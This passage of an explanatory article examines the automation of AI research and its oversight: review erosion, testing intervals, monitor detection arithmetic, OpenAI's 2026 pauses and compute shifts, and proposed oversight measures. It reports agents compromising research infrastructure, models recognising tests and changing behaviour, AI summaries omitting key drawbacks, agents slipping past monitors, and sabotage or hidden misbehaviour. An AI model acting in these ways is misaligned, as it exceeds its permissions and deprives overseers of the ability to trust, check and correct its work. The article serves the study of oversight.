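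But automation can also weaken review. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot faults. Gwern compares this to what happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation. Automated research may also produce results that are hard for people to understand, for instance because they use new mathematics. The newsletter The Attack Surface reports that 20 of 25 researchers interviewed at AI companies and universities ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, because capabilities could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee them. The interviews don't establish how likely this outcome is.

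Each successor needs its own tests before it takes over its predecessor's work. Unlike a bad code change, which may spoil one experiment, a faulty model can affect everything it later helps to build. If testing takes four weeks, it fills about 15% of the interval between models when a new one arrives every six months, and two-thirds when one arrives every six weeks. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Chan and colleagues note that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so the results may also be misleading. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

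Monitoring catches problems that tests miss. AISI describes it as examining a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to find mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies. Finding one can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

How much a monitor helps depends on whether anyone can stop the agent. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each improper action. If an agent takes 100 such actions without being stopped, the monitor will miss about ten. If the first detection stops the agent, the monitor will miss only about 0.11 improper actions on average before then. This assumes that each detection is independent, but an agent that has found a way past the monitor may go undetected every time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

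Whoever has the authority to stop the work also needs reliable information. Drexler expected senior people to keep control of strategic decisions, because they would have time to choose among the options AI systems suggested. The leading companies still work this way. But Gwern passes on a warning that a system's summary of its proposal may omit the drawback people would care about most. A manager who sees only that summary can formally approve or reject the project without being able to judge it.

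### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI used its authority to halt work several times in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training. (Containers are isolated environments for running programs.) It later restored the service with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Some other research continued.

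On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, OpenAI's most capable class of models, might have reached the company's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI then required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra models fell by 59.2%, while computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

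These percentages also show how large the two groups were. If Astra-class models had an allocation A before the restrictions and the others had B, then

0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

Researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips idled by the restrictions. This gives some support to Drexler's view that people can intervene for safety without halting research in general. It also fits his description of loosely connected projects, because a single self-improving agent would have no other models to switch to.

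But chip use is a poor measure of what the company lost. Researchers may learn much less from an hour of work on an older model than from an hour on Astra, or they may learn something they can apply to Astra later. The figures leave out the time staff spent moving their work and any delay to Astra's release. They also cover only one week at one company, and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. After the July shutdown, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, so a broader restriction can cause much larger losses.

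The August comparison also started from an unusual period. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing in Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures, so part of the 59.2% fall may have come from those tests ending.

The figures do not show that the restrictions made Astra safer or slowed AI development overall. The 85% is reassuring for a company worried that oversight will hold it back, but a government that wants a restriction to slow progress has reason to worry that much of the effort may just move elsewhere. OpenAI similarly argues that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how companies use the compute that new controls free up.

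### Measuring automation and oversight together

A company could report that agents do twice as much research as they did last year without revealing whether anyone checks that research. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 measures that cover the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and oversight. Six of them relate most directly to delegation.

| Measure | How to collect it | What it would indicate |
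|---|---|---|
| AI's part in major decisions | Ask staff when the company sets priorities, starts large runs or releases models | How far automation has reached beyond routine work, and how much oversight it needs |
| Faults in AI-produced work | Compare fault rates under different amounts of review | How much review misses |
| Tests of the oversight system | Tell an AI system to sabotage research in a closed environment and count how often the company catches it | Capacity to detect sabotage |
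| Real attempts at subversion | Record cases of agents sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Permission lists | Record what agents may do with and without human approval | How much authority the company has delegated |
| Use of compute | Divide it among research activities, including running AI internally | Whether agents are taking over more of the work |

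These measures are more useful together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions while the fault rate in its work rises, the company has a serious problem that neither figure would reveal alone. Each also has weaknesses. A sabotage test shows whether the company would catch an agent told to misbehave, but not how often agents misbehave without being told to. A count of real incidents includes only those that somebody detects, so better monitoring may raise the count.

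The 2026 disclosures cover automation better than oversight. OpenAI's September account describes how long agents run, how often they succeed and how much human help they need, but doesn't estimate how many faults get past review. Anthropic's figures from the same month do cover oversight. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. The public would then depend less on a company's decision to disclose its own failures.

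AISI's November primer also discusses both what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues had already concluded that existing benchmarks and other evidence were insufficient, and recommended collecting indicators more systematically. Some of these indicators would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

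Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to automate because its success is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. A company could start by asking its safety and pretraining teams the same questions about how much AI speeds up their work.
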